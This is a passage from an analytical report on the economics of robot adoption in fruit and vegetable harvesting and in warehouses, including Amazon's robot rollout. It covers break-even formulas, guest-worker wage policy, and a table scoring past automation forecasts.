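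This counts against the view that contact tasks always need touch, since a camera can apparently pick up enough clues from how objects move. It counts less against Brooks's claim about human-level dexterity, because a robot can insert a key without being able to do most of what a hand does. Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2 with a many-fingered hand fit his view better. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. People find the start of a thread largely by feel, so one would expect such a gap if touch matters. The robot also managed just 44% at tying a trash bag and 40% at a task with a ziplock bag.

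But newer models have improved quickly on some contact tasks, and low scores may only mean that a model needs more training. A fair test would compare the same robot trained on the same tasks with and without touch sensing. None of these results comes from such a test.

Amazon's stowing robot offers something close to a test of whether touch helps with a single step, estimating the free space in a bin. Using cameras alone, its software underestimated the space by 36 mm on average. After the robot had pushed against the contents and measured the resistance, the average error almost disappeared, but individual estimates were still unreliable, with a typical spread of 34 mm compared with 40 mm before. Force sensing also worked poorly with soft products, which don't transmit force consistently, and Amazon's engineers think the robot will need to watch such products with a camera as it inserts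 them. The robot's sense of touch is also much cruder than the one Brooks has in mind, since it measures forces on the gripper and has nothing like skin.

Even if Brooks is right about humanoids, his view may not apply to warehouse robots, which don't necessarily need human-like hands. In the survey after the 2015 contest, 15 of the 25 teams agreed that such hands were not essential for the wide use of autonomous robots, and five disagreed. Amazon's stowing robot supports the majority view. A person uses one hand to hold back the bands and make room, and the other to push the product in. The robot does this with a hook, a metal plank and a pair of conveyor belts, and works almost as fast as a person.

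## The cost of a farm machine against the cost of a worker

A warehouse can use a robot year-round, so one that works almost as fast as a person may soon pay for itself. A fruit grower might need a harvesting machine for only six weeks a year, and the machine can spoil fruit worth far more than the wages it saves. Growers can therefore have good reasons to reject a machine even if it works.

### The break-even condition

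A machine is cheaper than hand picking if

(K + U + W) / Q + L < h

K is the machine's yearly capital cost, which is the purchase price spread over its working life, plus interest. U is yearly upkeep, such as repairs and fuel, and W is the season's pay for the people who run the machine. Q is the number of pounds it picks in a season, so dividing these costs by Q gives a cost per pound. L is the value lost on each pound because the machine damages or misses more fruit than people would. h is the full cost of picking a pound by hand, including pay, supervision, recruitment and any housing.

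A short season raises the cost because K stays the same however little the machine picks. For a machine with price P, a life of n years and an interest rate r,

K = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At 8% interest, a $250,000 machine that lasts ten years costs about $37,000 a year. A grower who picks a million pounds a year with it pays less than 4 cents a pound for the machine, and one who picks 125,000 pounds pays 30 cents. Neighbors can share a machine, but their fruit tends to ripen in the same few weeks.

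Blueberries show how much L matters. By Philip Martin's figures, a machine saves about 30 cents on each pound it picks but loses at least $1 on each pound that has to be frozen instead of sold fresh. Let x be the extra share of the crop that goes to the freezer because a machine picked it. The machine is cheaper only if

x × ($2.00 − $1.00) < $0.50 − $0.20

so x has to stay below 30%. If frozen berries sell for 80 cents, each downgraded pound loses $1.20 and the limit falls to 25%. Martin puts the price of a blueberry harvester at $200,000 to $300,000, so a grower with only 125,000 pounds to pick could lose the whole saving to the cost of buying one.

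The limit applies only to berries that would otherwise have sold fresh. Some hand-picked berries are frozen too, and the grower has wasted 30 cents a pound on those. Martin therefore suggests that better forecasts of whether berries will be sold fresh or frozen could speed mechanization. A grower who knew in advance which fields would supply the freezer could pick those by machine and the rest by hand.

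For apples the margin is much narrower, because hand picking costs so little per pound. The farm-economics magazine Choices gives $30 a bin as an example of the going rate for apple pickers in Washington State. A bin holds about 925 pounds, so pickers earn about 3.2 cents a pound. Suppose a fresh apple is worth 30 cents a pound more to the grower than one sold for juice. Even a free machine that needed no operator would cost the grower more than hand picking if it downgraded more than about 11% of the crop to juice. If housing, travel and supervision doubled the cost of hand picking, the limit would still be only about 22%. Diane Charlton, an economist at Montana State University, likewise says of apple robots that small losses from bruising or missed fruit quickly become large losses of revenue.

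### A lettuce machine that saved less than a cent a head

In the 1970s Johnson and Zahara, the two US Department of Agriculture economists who estimated how lettuce machines would affect jobs, also worked out what the machines would cost. They compared hand crews with a prototype that selected, cut and trimmed the heads while workers on board packed them. The table uses 1975 prices.

| | Hand cutting | Machine cutting |
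|---|---|---|
| Workers in the crew | 38 | 24 |
| Cartons per hour | 560 | 480 |
| Cartons per worker per hour | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Labor cost per carton | $0.59 | $0.38 |
| Equipment cost per carton | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| Cartons, selling and supervision | $0.78 | $0.76 |
| Total cost per carton | $1.40 | $1.21 |

The machine raised output per worker by about a third but cut the total cost by only 14%. With 24 heads to a carton, it saved 0.8 cents a head, when stores were charging 39 cents. The machine replaced 18 cutters, but it needed a driver and four people to check its work, and others still packed, closed and loaded the cartons by hand. More than half of the total cost went to things the machine barely affected.

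These figures assume that the machine works 2,240 hours a year. A large firm could reach that total by moving the machine between California's Salinas Valley, with a six-month season, and the Imperial Valley, with a four-month season. At 560 hours, the fixed cost of the equipment rises from 4.1 to 16.3 cents a carton. Johnson and Zahara wrote that hand and machine cutting cost the same at about 560 hours, but in their table the machine is still 11 cents cheaper. Extending the table's figures puts the break-even point at around 280 hours.

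They had no measurements of how much lettuce the machine would damage. They calculated that an extra loss of 13% of the crop would cancel the saving, but the limit is just over 10% with their final cost figures. Even that limit is generous, because it assumes that growers pay nothing to harvest the heads they lose. If the damage appeared only after packing, when a carton was worth $3, an extra loss of less than 7% would cancel the saving.

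Hand crews had also become much more productive. In 1963 a crew of 72, paid by the hour, cut each field three or four times and produced five or six cartons per worker per hour. By 1973 a crew half that size, paid by the carton, cut each field twice and produced 14.7. Reorganizing the work had produced this gain without any new technology. An engineer who set out in 1963 to design a lettuce harvester with triple the output of a hand crew would have found ten years later that the same machine would outproduce a hand crew by only about 12%.

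The machine also offered little to a manufacturer. Johnson and Zahara calculated that about 87 machines could have cut all the lettuce in California and Arizona. At the assumed price of $44,000 each, sales would have totaled less than $4 million, with replacements about every five years. They expected a market of perhaps 100 to 200 machines once growers had some spare capacity, still too few for farm-machinery companies to spend much on development. Growers as a group could have saved around $16 million a year, but no single grower or manufacturer stood to gain enough to take on the risk.

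### What farms have adopted

The table covers the main US fruit crops. The grape percentages come from Martin (2024), and the apple figure comes from AIFS, the food-systems institute at Davis, also in 2024.

| Crop | Adoption share | Main influence on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wine grapes, California | 90% | Wineries crush the fruit anyway |
| Raisin grapes, California | About a third | Machines need new vines and trellises |
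| Fresh apples | Close to zero | Bruised fruit goes to low-price processors |
| Strawberries | Mostly picked by hand | Fruit is delicate and ripens unevenly |
| Table grapes | Mostly picked by hand | Machines struggle to find and cut bunches without damage |

Machine harvesting is more common for wine grapes than for table grapes largely because a split grape costs a winery almost nothing but can spoil a bunch in a shop. The two are nearly the same fruit, so the difference has little to do with how well a machine can detach a grape.

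Milking robots have an even bigger advantage because cows need milking every day. A robot that runs 20 hours a day works 7,300 hours a year, about twenty times as long as a harvester that runs 60 hours a week for six weeks. It also handles a product that does not bruise. Dairies have also had more reason to buy robots because they can't use H-2A visas, which cover only temporary or seasonal jobs, to hire workers for year-round milking.

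Self-steering tractors, now common on large crop farms, also avoid most of the problem. The farmer needs a tractor anyway, can use the steering equipment for several jobs a year, and risks little of the crop. But the equipment usually assists a driver instead of replacing one, so its spread is weak evidence of how soon farms will do without workers. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026), the government approved 36,786 guest-worker positions for equipment operators in the nine months to June 2026.

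Growers of crops that are still picked by hand have bought equipment that makes pickers faster. Strawberry growers can pay more than $100,000 for a conveyor belt that travels ahead of the pickers and saves them walking, although disputes over how far to lower piece rates have slowed its spread in northern California. Apple growers use platforms instead of ladders. This equipment lowers the cost of picking each pound, as reorganizing the lettuce crews did, so a robot has to be even cheaper to replace the pickers.

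### How wages move the break-even point

Let w be the hourly cost of labor, a the hours of work needed to pick a pound by hand, and b the hours needed with a machine. Let c be the machine's other costs per pound, including spoiled fruit. Machine and hand picking then cost the same at a wage of

w = c / (a − b)

Above that wage the machine is cheaper. Johnson and Zahara found that a 40% rise in wages would have increased the machine's cost advantage for lettuce from 20 to 28 cents a carton. But the formula works only if b is smaller than a, because if workers pick no more with a machine than without it, no wage makes the machine cheaper.

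Apple robots may not yet meet that condition. The two-arm robot that Zhu and colleagues tested would pick only about a third as many apples an hour as a person, or two-thirds if it never had to move to the next tree. As long as each robot needs its own operator, higher wages make it less competitive with human pickers. One operator would have to run three robots at the lower speed, or two at the higher speed, before higher wages made the robots more competitive.

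A slow robot also saves very little in wages. Martin gives a piece rate of $2 for eight pounds of strawberries, or 25 cents a pound. A robot that picks one 20-gram berry every six seconds gathers about 26 pounds an hour, which a person would pick for $6.60. To be worth using, the robot can cost no more per hour than that amount plus whatever the grower saves on supervising and housing pickers. If it ran 3,000 hours a year, it would replace about $20,000 of picking. Doubling its speed would help as much as doubling the piece rate, and seems much more likely.

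American farmworkers who weren't supervisors earned an average of $18.12 an hour in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions. That was 30% more than the $13.99 that Martin gives for 2019, but most of the increase was inflation. Across all jobs, workers with only a high-school diploma earned $23.73.

Federal policy has recently pushed down wages for guest workers. H-2A employers must pay at least the highest of several rates, which include the state minimum wage, any prevailing rate for the crop, and a special minimum called the Adverse Effect Wage Rate. In October 2025 the Labor Department changed how it calculates the special minimum, lowering it by $1.12 to $3.18 an hour, depending on the state. The farm-news service DTN (2025) put the saving to employers at $2.46 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *New Adverse Effect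 Wage Rate Methodology for Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* explains that the new rates allow for the value of the housing employers provide. Domel, who writes for the Texas Farm Bureau, gives the national rate for entry-level work in 2026–27 as $12.31.

A cut of this size can change a grower's decision. Suppose blueberry pickers cost $18 an hour and the new rule lowers that to $16. If the cost of hand picking falls in proportion, from 50 cents a pound to 44, the machine saves 24 cents a pound instead of 30, and the share of the crop it can downgrade before those savings disappear falls from 30% to 24%. The effect will be smaller where a state minimum wage or a prevailing piece rate keeps pay up.

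The cut may not last. On August 26, 2026, a federal court in California ruled the new method unlawful and ordered the Labor Department to replace the current rates by December 30. The current rates stay in force until it does. Employers may eventually owe back pay for work done since September 2, though the U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) states that nobody owes any yet. A grower deciding on a ten-year investment therefore does not know what labor will cost next season.

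### Guest workers and imports

Growers have meanwhile been hiring guest workers in record numbers. Castillo's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate* reports that the government certified 317,619 H-2A positions in fiscal 2021 and 398,258 in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Castillo is an economist at the American Farm Bureau Federation, which represents farmers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2025) reports 349,867 certified positions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, up from 317,408 in the same months of the previous year.

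All of that growth came in the first six months. Between April and June the government certified about 4% fewer positions than a year earlier. Castillo (2026) used data from the first half of the year to project about 435,000 positions for fiscal 2026. If the last quarter matched that of the previous year, the total would be about 431,000, which is close to the projection despite the slowdown.

H-2A workers cost farmers more than their hourly wages. Farmers also provide housing, and they can lose $300 to $400 a day for each worker who arrives late, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever*. A machine already on the farm avoids that risk, though it can break down during the harvest. Still, the Labor Department expects the program to pass 500,000 workers by 2030, more than the Bracero Program had at its peak, according to the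 Center for Immigration Studies' *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers*. To reach that number, the program would need to grow just under 5% a year from the 2025 figure, which is slower than its recent pace.

Imports limit how much a grower can spend on either workers or machines. About 60% of the fresh fruit and about 35% of the fresh vegetables that Americans buy are imported. Mexico supplies half of the imported fruit and three-quarters of the imported vegetables, and about a million people work on its export farms. If American wages rise but the price of melons does not, a grower may lose money on hand picking and still be unable to afford a machine.

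The effect of imports on mechanization depends on whether a proven machine exists. Martin argues that imports encourage growers of blueberries and wine grapes to mechanize, because lower prices force them to cut costs and they can buy a machine that does so. Growers of table grapes, melons and fresh tomatoes have no such machine, and falling prices make them reluctant to invest in an untested one. Apples look more promising because the United States exports more fresh apples than it imports, so growers could be fairly confident of still having a market after paying for a robot.

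### Waiting for a better machine

A grower may do better to turn down a machine that would pay for itself if a much better one is coming soon. Suppose a robot costs $300,000, lasts ten years and saves $50,000 a year in picking costs. Ignoring interest, a grower who buys it gains $200,000 over its life. Suppose also that in three years a robot with the same price and lifespan will save $80,000 a year. A grower who waits for it saves nothing for three years, then saves $560,000 over the next seven while using up $210,000 of the robot's value. That is a gain of $350,000 over the same ten years, so buying the first robot would be unwise unless it held its resale value.

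Growers in New Zealand seem to have reasoned this way. For *Robot-ready*, Legun and Burch (2021) interviewed apple growers there around the time of a 2019 trial of a Silicon Valley robot that sucked fruit off the tree. Many of the growers thought such a machine was a decade away from being usable in a commercial orchard, while some expected it sooner and others thought it would never happen. They said the robot was slow, struggled with any variation, and made a lot of noise, which some thought their neighbors would not put up with. The decade has a few years left, but so far these growers' forecasts have been more accurate than those of the companies promising robots within two years.

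Most of the growers still expected robots to play a part in the industry's future, and many were preparing for it. Preparing an orchard for robots is much less risky than buying a robot. Trees trained into flat walls of fruit are also easier for people to pick, so they repay some of their cost even if the robots never arrive. A grower whose robot fails has to pay for both the machine and a crew to do its work.

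### Whether enforcement will speed adoption

Some people in the industry have long expected rising wages and a shortage of workers to lead farms to adopt robots. In Robohub's *The agricultural labor conundrum* (2017), Frank Tobe, the publisher of a robotics news site, argued that low wages had held back the use of robots. Farm wages were already rising, but growers responded by planting less or switching to crops that needed fewer workers. Tobe thought "the time is ripe" for that to change. He cited Tractica's forecast of 594,000 farm robot shipments in 2024, which was lower than its earlier forecast but still far too high.

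The case is stronger now than it was in 2017 because the government is removing workers as well as making it harder for new ones to arrive. FreshPlaza reported that President Trump said in June 2025 that immigration enforcement was taking long-time workers off farms. Martin's figures imply that about a million farmworkers are in the country illegally. If enforcement removed one in ten of them within a year, farms would lose about 100,000 workers. The H-2A guest worker program took four years to add 80,000 positions, so growers could not easily replace that many people with guest workers, particularly if they had no housing for them.

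The AG Information Network of the West's *Technology Decisions and H-2A Continues to Grow* (2026) reports that high labor costs and low crop prices have pushed California farmers to look for labor-saving technology. This is a sign of demand, but it may not lead to purchases, because low crop prices also leave farmers with less money to spend on a machine.

The strongest evidence against the forecast is how the government responded when farmers complained. Trump said "We can't let our farmers not have anybody," and told three departments to work together on farm labor. A few months later the Labor Department lowered the minimum wage for guest workers. Immigration enforcement had made labor scarcer, but the new rule made it cheaper to replace the lost workers legally, and growers applied for more guest workers. Many forecasts depend on a shortage of workers, but that shortage is partly a political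 choice, and farmers have a good deal of influence over it.

Tighter enforcement will probably speed adoption where growers can already buy a suitable machine, as they can for raisins and blueberries. It can speed adoption much less for apples and strawberries until the robots become faster or one operator can look after several. Charlton thinks robots will be economically viable for harvesting fruit only if labor costs keep rising and the technology improves. Martin expects people to keep picking most strawberries until about 2034, with a growing share of the crop coming from Mexico.

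Congress could also weaken the case for machines that already pay for themselves. A House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would open the H-2A program to year-round work, including jobs in greenhouses and on dairies, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline*. Dairy farmers choosing between scarce local workers and a milking robot could then hire guest workers instead.

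## Warehouses that run robots at scale

Growers have bought few harvesting robots, but Amazon has put more than a million robots into its warehouses. Most of them move goods, while people still do most of the picking. The company also has about ten times as many employees as in 2014.

### From cranes to robot arms

Warehouse operators began by automating the movement of whole pallets and boxes. Automated cranes, which date from the 1960s, run along tall racks and fetch a pallet or a bin, so nobody has to drive a forklift down the aisle. Later versions use small shuttles. *The Future of Warehouse Work* (Gutelius and Theodore, 2019) describes shuttle systems as the most efficient automation then available. But they are expensive, hard to move, and limited to goods below a fixed size and weight.

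Large conveyors and sorters followed in the 1990s. They carry boxes across the building and send each one to the right loading door, so workers do less walking and sorting. Before buying them, owners had to forecast order volumes at least ten years ahead. At one warehouse, holiday orders rose tenfold, which was more than the conveyors could handle. The operator switched to a mostly manual process and hired hundreds of extra workers.

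In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva, a Massachusetts company that made robots for goods-to-person systems. A Kiva robot, which looks like a large robot vacuum cleaner, slides under a set of shelves, lifts up to 750 pounds and drives to a station, where a worker takes out the product. Nobody walks among the shelves, so the warehouse doesn't need wide aisles. By December 2014 ten Amazon warehouses had the robots, including one in Tracy, California, with 3,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014).

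The robots made the worker's job simpler as well as less tiring. A retailer that had bought Kiva's system told Gutelius and Theodore that it was much easier to learn than a handheld scanner with many menus, so temporary workers soon became productive. But workers who no longer walk spend more of the day repeating the same few movements. A 2025 study in *ILR Review* found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind that repetitive work causes, as IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) reports.

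Other warehouses bought mobile robots that work among the pickers. Some lead a worker from shelf to shelf and set the pace, while others carry full containers to the packing area. Machines also began to bag and box orders. Managers told Gutelius and Theodore that automating the packing at a busy online warehouse eliminates 20 to 30 packing jobs.

Robot arms came last, and Amazon used them for sealed parcels before loose products. Its Robin arm takes packed orders off a conveyor and puts each one on a small mobile robot. The Vulcan robots that stow products in fabric bins arrived several years later. The newer machines have not replaced the older ones. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) reports that wheeled robots called Hercules work alongside packing machines at the company's Kent warehouse.

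### Why transport came before picking

A Kiva robot lifts the same kind of shelf unit every time and never touches the products, so Amazon can add thousands of new products without changing the robot. A picking arm has to deal with each product's shape, weight and packaging. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, holds a weekly gathering where engineers watch videos of their robots failing. In *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, Church describes a robot squeezing yoghurt pouches too hard and another pulling out one shampoo bottle and bringing down ten more.

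Robot arms worked earlier where the products were more alike. The clothing retailer Gap was using them by 2019 in a warehouse where garments arrived in standard packaging. But a manager at another clothing company told Gutelius and Theodore that some robots would be unsuitable for expensive dresses, which have to arrive without wrinkles.

Automating transport also offered a larger saving than automating picking. In the breakdown that de Koster and colleagues reproduce, traveling and searching take up 70% of a picker's time, while a perfect picking arm would save at most another 15%.

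Even that smaller saving may partly be work moved elsewhere. Gutelius and Theodore describe a leading picking machine that relied on remote staff whenever it could not determine how to grasp an item. Counts of warehouse workers may omit these staff, so a robot can reduce warehouse employment by more than it reduces the labor needed to fill an order.

### Amazon's robots and employees

The table lists the robot totals Amazon has announced alongside the employee counts from its annual reports. The robot figures are rounded and come from different times of year.

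| Year | Robots | Employees at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15,000 | 154,000 |
| 2018 | 100,000 | 648,000 |
| 2019 | 200,000 | 798,000 |
| 2021 | 350,000 | 1,608,000 |
| 2022 | 520,000 | 1,541,000 |
| 2023 | 750,000 | 1,525,000 |
| 2025 | 1,000,000 | More than 1.5 million |

Amazon delivered its millionth robot to a warehouse in Japan in mid-2025, when it had robots at more than 300 sites. The company still had more than 1.5 million workers in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). Koetsier thinks the number of robots may also have reached 1.5 million (2026, *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*).

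From 2014 to 2021 Amazon added about 335,000 robots and 1.45 million employees. Over the next four years it added 650,000 robots while the number of employees stayed roughly flat. Depending on which period they looked at, someone could conclude that robots and jobs grow together or that robots ended hiring.

Amazon's figures don't reliably support either conclusion. The company hired heavily during the pandemic, so its 2021 headcount is an unusually high starting point. The headcount also includes office staff and grocery workers but excludes the many delivery drivers who work for contractors. The robot total mostly counts machines that carry things, so it doesn't show how much picking is automated.

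Parcels per employee is a poor measure for separating the labor Amazon's robots save from the company's growth. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2025 that the number of packages Amazon shipped itself had risen from about 175 per employee in 2015 to about 3,870, but robots can't account for most of that 22-fold increase. In 2015 other carriers delivered most of Amazon's orders, and the count excluded those parcels. Amazon then built its own delivery network, which relies heavily on contractors' drivers, so the number of parcels rose much faster than the number of employees.

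Staffing per site is a little more informative. Amazon's warehouses averaged fewer workers per site in 2025 than at any time in the previous 16 years, according to Fortune (2025). Robots probably contributed, but a company can also lower this average by opening more small sites. Fortune (2024) reports that more than 75% of Amazon's orders start in a building with robots. That share is high, but people may still do most of the work on those orders.

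### Tracy, California

A newer Amazon warehouse in Tracy opened in 2023 and covers about 130,000 square meters. It opened with about 1,000 employees and now has more than 3,000, along with hundreds of robots, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account of a visit by Business Insider. Amazon attributes the hiring to higher demand.

The robots do save labor at Tracy. The site's manager, Mohammed Khan, says that one Robin arm sorts as much as two to seven people used to by hand. Amazon says its newer, more automated warehouses are about 25% more productive. If that figure means output per worker and applies to Tracy, the same orders would take about 3,750 people in an older building, and robots would have saved 750 jobs' worth of work while the staff grew by 2,000. But a new warehouse takes time to fill up, so its opening headcount is a poor baseline,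 and the growth at Tracy is weak evidence about Amazon's hiring as a whole.

Some employees who used to sort parcels now watch the robots, clear jams and check that goods have gone to the right place. Others have trained for maintenance work. The newer warehouses have about 30% more skilled jobs in engineering, maintenance and reliability, but such jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 10 of every 100 jobs, a 30% increase would add three, so most sorters could not move into one.

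People still deal with damaged products and wrong labels and load the trucks. Loading is hard to automate because the worker has to fit boxes of many sizes together without wasting space. At Amazon's warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, robots bring containers of packages to the loading door, where people take over, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. Amazon is looking into automating loading too.

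Amazon's managers are reluctant to forecast what will happen to these jobs. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Khan said he could not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse workers, or even himself. Church reports that the company's chief technologist also refused to guarantee that all jobs would remain. Both answers are more cautious than Amazon's usual message that robots support employees rather than replace them.

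### Blue Jay

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a group of robot arms that worked together to pick, stow and consolidate products. It combined three robot stations into one and could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores, according to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon was testing it at a site in South Carolina and expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery.

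On February 25, 2026, four months after the announcement, Amazon added a note saying it was no longer using Blue Jay. In the note, Amazon gave no reason but said the underlying technology would continue to support employees. Amazon may well reuse parts of the system, but its forecast for Blue Jay failed.

The 75% figure measured the range of products Blue Jay could handle, not how often it succeeded or how much it cost per item. Even if 75% of the products customers ordered were suitable, and suitability did not depend on what else was in the order, the robot could complete only about 42% of three-item orders without help (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

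Blue Jay is also a warning about faster development. Amazon took it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier systems such as Robin. Engineers used AI and detailed simulations to try out dozens of prototypes. These tools can get a robot into a warehouse sooner, but they may not show whether it will be worth keeping. If AI lets companies test many more robots, announcements could increase much faster than lasting deployments.

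### Warehouses outside Amazon

Amazon owns its robots and can spread development costs over hundreds of sites. DHL and GXO, which run warehouses for other companies, have a harder decision about whether to automate because they can lose a customer before a machine has paid for itself. Gutelius and Theodore (2023), in *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*, found that many contracts in this business last three years or less. A contractor that spent $3 million on a conveyor saving $750,000 a year, for example, would need four years to recover the money. If the customer left after three years and the next one had no use for the conveyor, the contractor would lose $750,000.

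Mobile robots reduce this risk because a contractor can lease them or move them to another building. By 2023 both DHL and GXO had announced they would use more of them at some sites. The robots still need a high volume of orders and products spread widely through the building, or they get in each other's way. GXO now plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots from Apptronik as well, according to Koetsier.

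Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of warehouses that use robots. ABI Research counted 2,500 US warehouses with robots at the end of 2018 and forecast 23,000 by 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Warehousing employment stalled in 2019. Why?* (2019). But the government counted about 15,000 warehousing sites of any kind in 2016, and that total had probably grown to no more than about 21,000 by 2024. ABI's forecast was therefore higher than the official count of all warehouses, presumably because ABI included buildings that the government assigns to other industries.

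Interact Analysis's stricter count of 5,500 sites in 2024 gives a much lower share. If half of those sites were in the United States, about one in eight American warehouses would have order-fulfillment robots. That is a rough guess, but it fits other signs of slow adoption. In 2019, at least a third of US warehouses lacked the management software that many robots depend on.

The share of warehouses with robots also understates how many workers the robots affect. Warehouses with at least 100 workers made up 12% of US sites in 2016 but employed 73% of the industry's workers. If all of those warehouses and no others had robots, a forecaster could accurately say that 88% of warehouses had no robots or that 73% of warehouse workers had robots at their site.

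### The forecast for 2024 to 2029

Gutelius and Theodore were more cautious than most people writing about robots in 2019. They interviewed 29 people, including warehouse operators, consultants and technology suppliers, and attended trade shows. They forecast that over the next five to ten years the warehouse industry would probably avoid widespread job losses and its total employment would keep rising. They expected adoption to be uneven and many jobs to become faster-paced, less skilled and more closely monitored.

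The employment forecast was right after five years. The industry had just over a million workers at the time of the forecast and 1.9 million in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *Checking the count* (2026). The forecast of uneven adoption also held up. In a 2023 follow-up based on 45 further interviews and several industry conferences, Gutelius and Theodore found no major shift in investment, even after the pandemic had made workers scarce. Most operators had relied on overtime, temporary staff and more recruitment. The follow-up is useful evidence, but they were in effect assessing their own forecast.

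The 2019 study's forecast about job quality is harder to score because it included no threshold for how much faster or less skilled the work would become. The Center for Labor Research and Education at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the study with Working Partnerships USA, a group that campaigns for workers. That backing could have encouraged the researchers to emphasize harm to workers, but it gave them no obvious reason to play down job losses.

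The forecast may not have taken much skill, because warehouse employment had been rising since 2001 and anyone who extended the trend would also have been right. But at the time there was some reason to doubt that the trend would continue. The consulting firm Bain had predicted that automation could eliminate 70% of warehouse job roles. FreightWaves noticed that employment growth had slowed from 8% a year to 2.7% in 2019 and thought that automation had reached a turning point. It still expected jobs to grow in some parts of the industry, but it wrongly treated one slow year as a sign of lasting change.

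Gutelius and Theodore understood why robots and hiring could increase together. An online warehouse uses about three times as many workers as a traditional one, because people have to pick single items instead of moving full boxes. The pandemic, which they could not have foreseen, probably made their forecast look better. The second deadline is October 2029, so a large fall in employment before then could still prove their ten-year forecast wrong.

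### How much work warehouses do

Better data on output would help show how much labor robots have saved. Oxford Economics reports that US warehouse employment nearly tripled, from 749,000 in 2014 to 1.9 million in 2024, though those figures show it growing to about two and a half times its 2014 level. Oxford Economics' *盘点* (2026), a copy of the same report on a Chinese website, gives the government's figures for the industry's output, which grew by only 63% from 2013 to 2023, from $110 billion to $180 billion, unadjusted for inflation.

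Taken literally, these figures imply that output per worker fell by about 36%, although the two periods differ by a year. They do not show that robots made workers less productive, because warehouse output is hard to measure. Goods often pass through several warehouses without changing owner, so the work done on them may have no market price. A warehouse that switches from shipping full pallets to packing single toothbrushes also does far more work for each dollar of goods. The official figures cannot separate these effects from any labor that robots saved.

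Oxford Economics calls its 2026 study a consulting report but names no client in the summary. Amazon funded an earlier Oxford Economics study, *亚马逊投资对当地社区的社会经济影响*, on how Amazon's investments affect local communities. That does not show that Amazon paid for the 2026 report, though a large warehouse operator would welcome the report's argument that official statistics undervalue the industry. The report's employment totals, which matter most for scoring the forecasts, are less open to interpretation than that argument.

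### The MIT forecast for 2028 to 2030

In September 2020 Mehta and Levy made a bolder forecast in *Warehousing, Trucking, and Technology*, written for MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future. Levy had helped develop economists' distinction between routine and non-routine work. He and Mehta wrote that online shopping, which creates jobs, was "winning decisively" against automation, which removes them. But they thought automation would "likely be significantly stronger" in eight to ten years. It would then reduce the total number of jobs and shift those that remained toward technicians, analysts and other skilled workers.

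This forecast has a deadline between September 2028 and September 2030, so it is too early to score. "Reducing the total number of jobs" could mean fewer jobs than in 2020, fewer than at some later peak, or fewer than there would have been without automation. The forecast also covers trucking and freight brokers, so a fall in warehouse jobs alone would not settle it.

On the first reading, the forecast now looks unlikely to come true for warehouses. If the industry had about 1.2 million workers in 2020, employment would have to fall by more than 7% a year from its 2024 level to return to that number by 2030. Instead, warehouse jobs increased for a fourth month in a row in May 2026, according to *Warehouse Wisdom, Weekly* (2026). The second reading requires only a sustained decline from the peak. The third may already be true, but nobody can observe how many people warehouses would have hired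 without robots.

The expected shift toward skilled work has not happened yet either. Engineers, software developers and maintenance workers are among the fastest-growing groups in warehouses, but they started from small numbers. Jobs moving materials by hand or with equipment rose from 66% of warehouse employment in 2014 to 73% in 2024, according to Oxford Economics. Almost four-fifths of the jobs added over the decade were of this kind.

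Mehta and Levy expected the change to come late, so slow progress in the first few years is not strong evidence against their forecast. But warehouse automation grew only modestly in 2025, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Supply Chain by the Numbers for March 12, 2026* (2026), and the first date they forecast is now less than two years away.

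## Recurring errors, and how to correct forecasts made now

The table lists sixteen forecasts whose dates have passed. Most are about farm or warehouse work, and two are broader forecasts of what machines would be able to do.

| Source | Date | Claim | Horizon (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Capability: machines can do any work a person can do | 20 | Not met |
| Sims | 1969 | Adoption: machines harvest several more crops | 5 | Probably right, but vague |
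| Michigan State study | 1970 | Adoption: farms no longer need seasonal workers | 10 | Not met |
| Zepp | 1973 | Adoption: machines harvest at most 10% of Florida's fresh tomatoes | 4–6 | Almost certainly right |
| Sarig and colleagues | 2000 | Adoption: more Florida orange growers use machines | 10 | Share rose to almost 8%, then fell to 2% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2008 | Employment: 0.8% fewer freight laborers | 10 | 27.5% more |
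| Huffman | 2010 | Availability: harvesters for fresh apples on sale | 10 at most | Not met |
| Tractica | 2015 | Adoption: farm robot shipments grow 30-fold | 9 | Roughly tripled |
| AI researchers surveyed | 2016 | Capability: even chance that a robot can fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.5 | Not met |
| IFR | 2016 | Adoption: makers sell 175,000 logistics robots by 2019 | 3 | Too low |
| Abundant Robotics | 2017 | Availability: apple picker on sale | 2 | Not met |
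| ABI Research | 2019 | Adoption: 50,000 warehouses use robots | 6 | About right by ABI's own count |
| ABI Research | 2019 | Adoption: those warehouses have 4 million robots | 6 | Probably less than half that |
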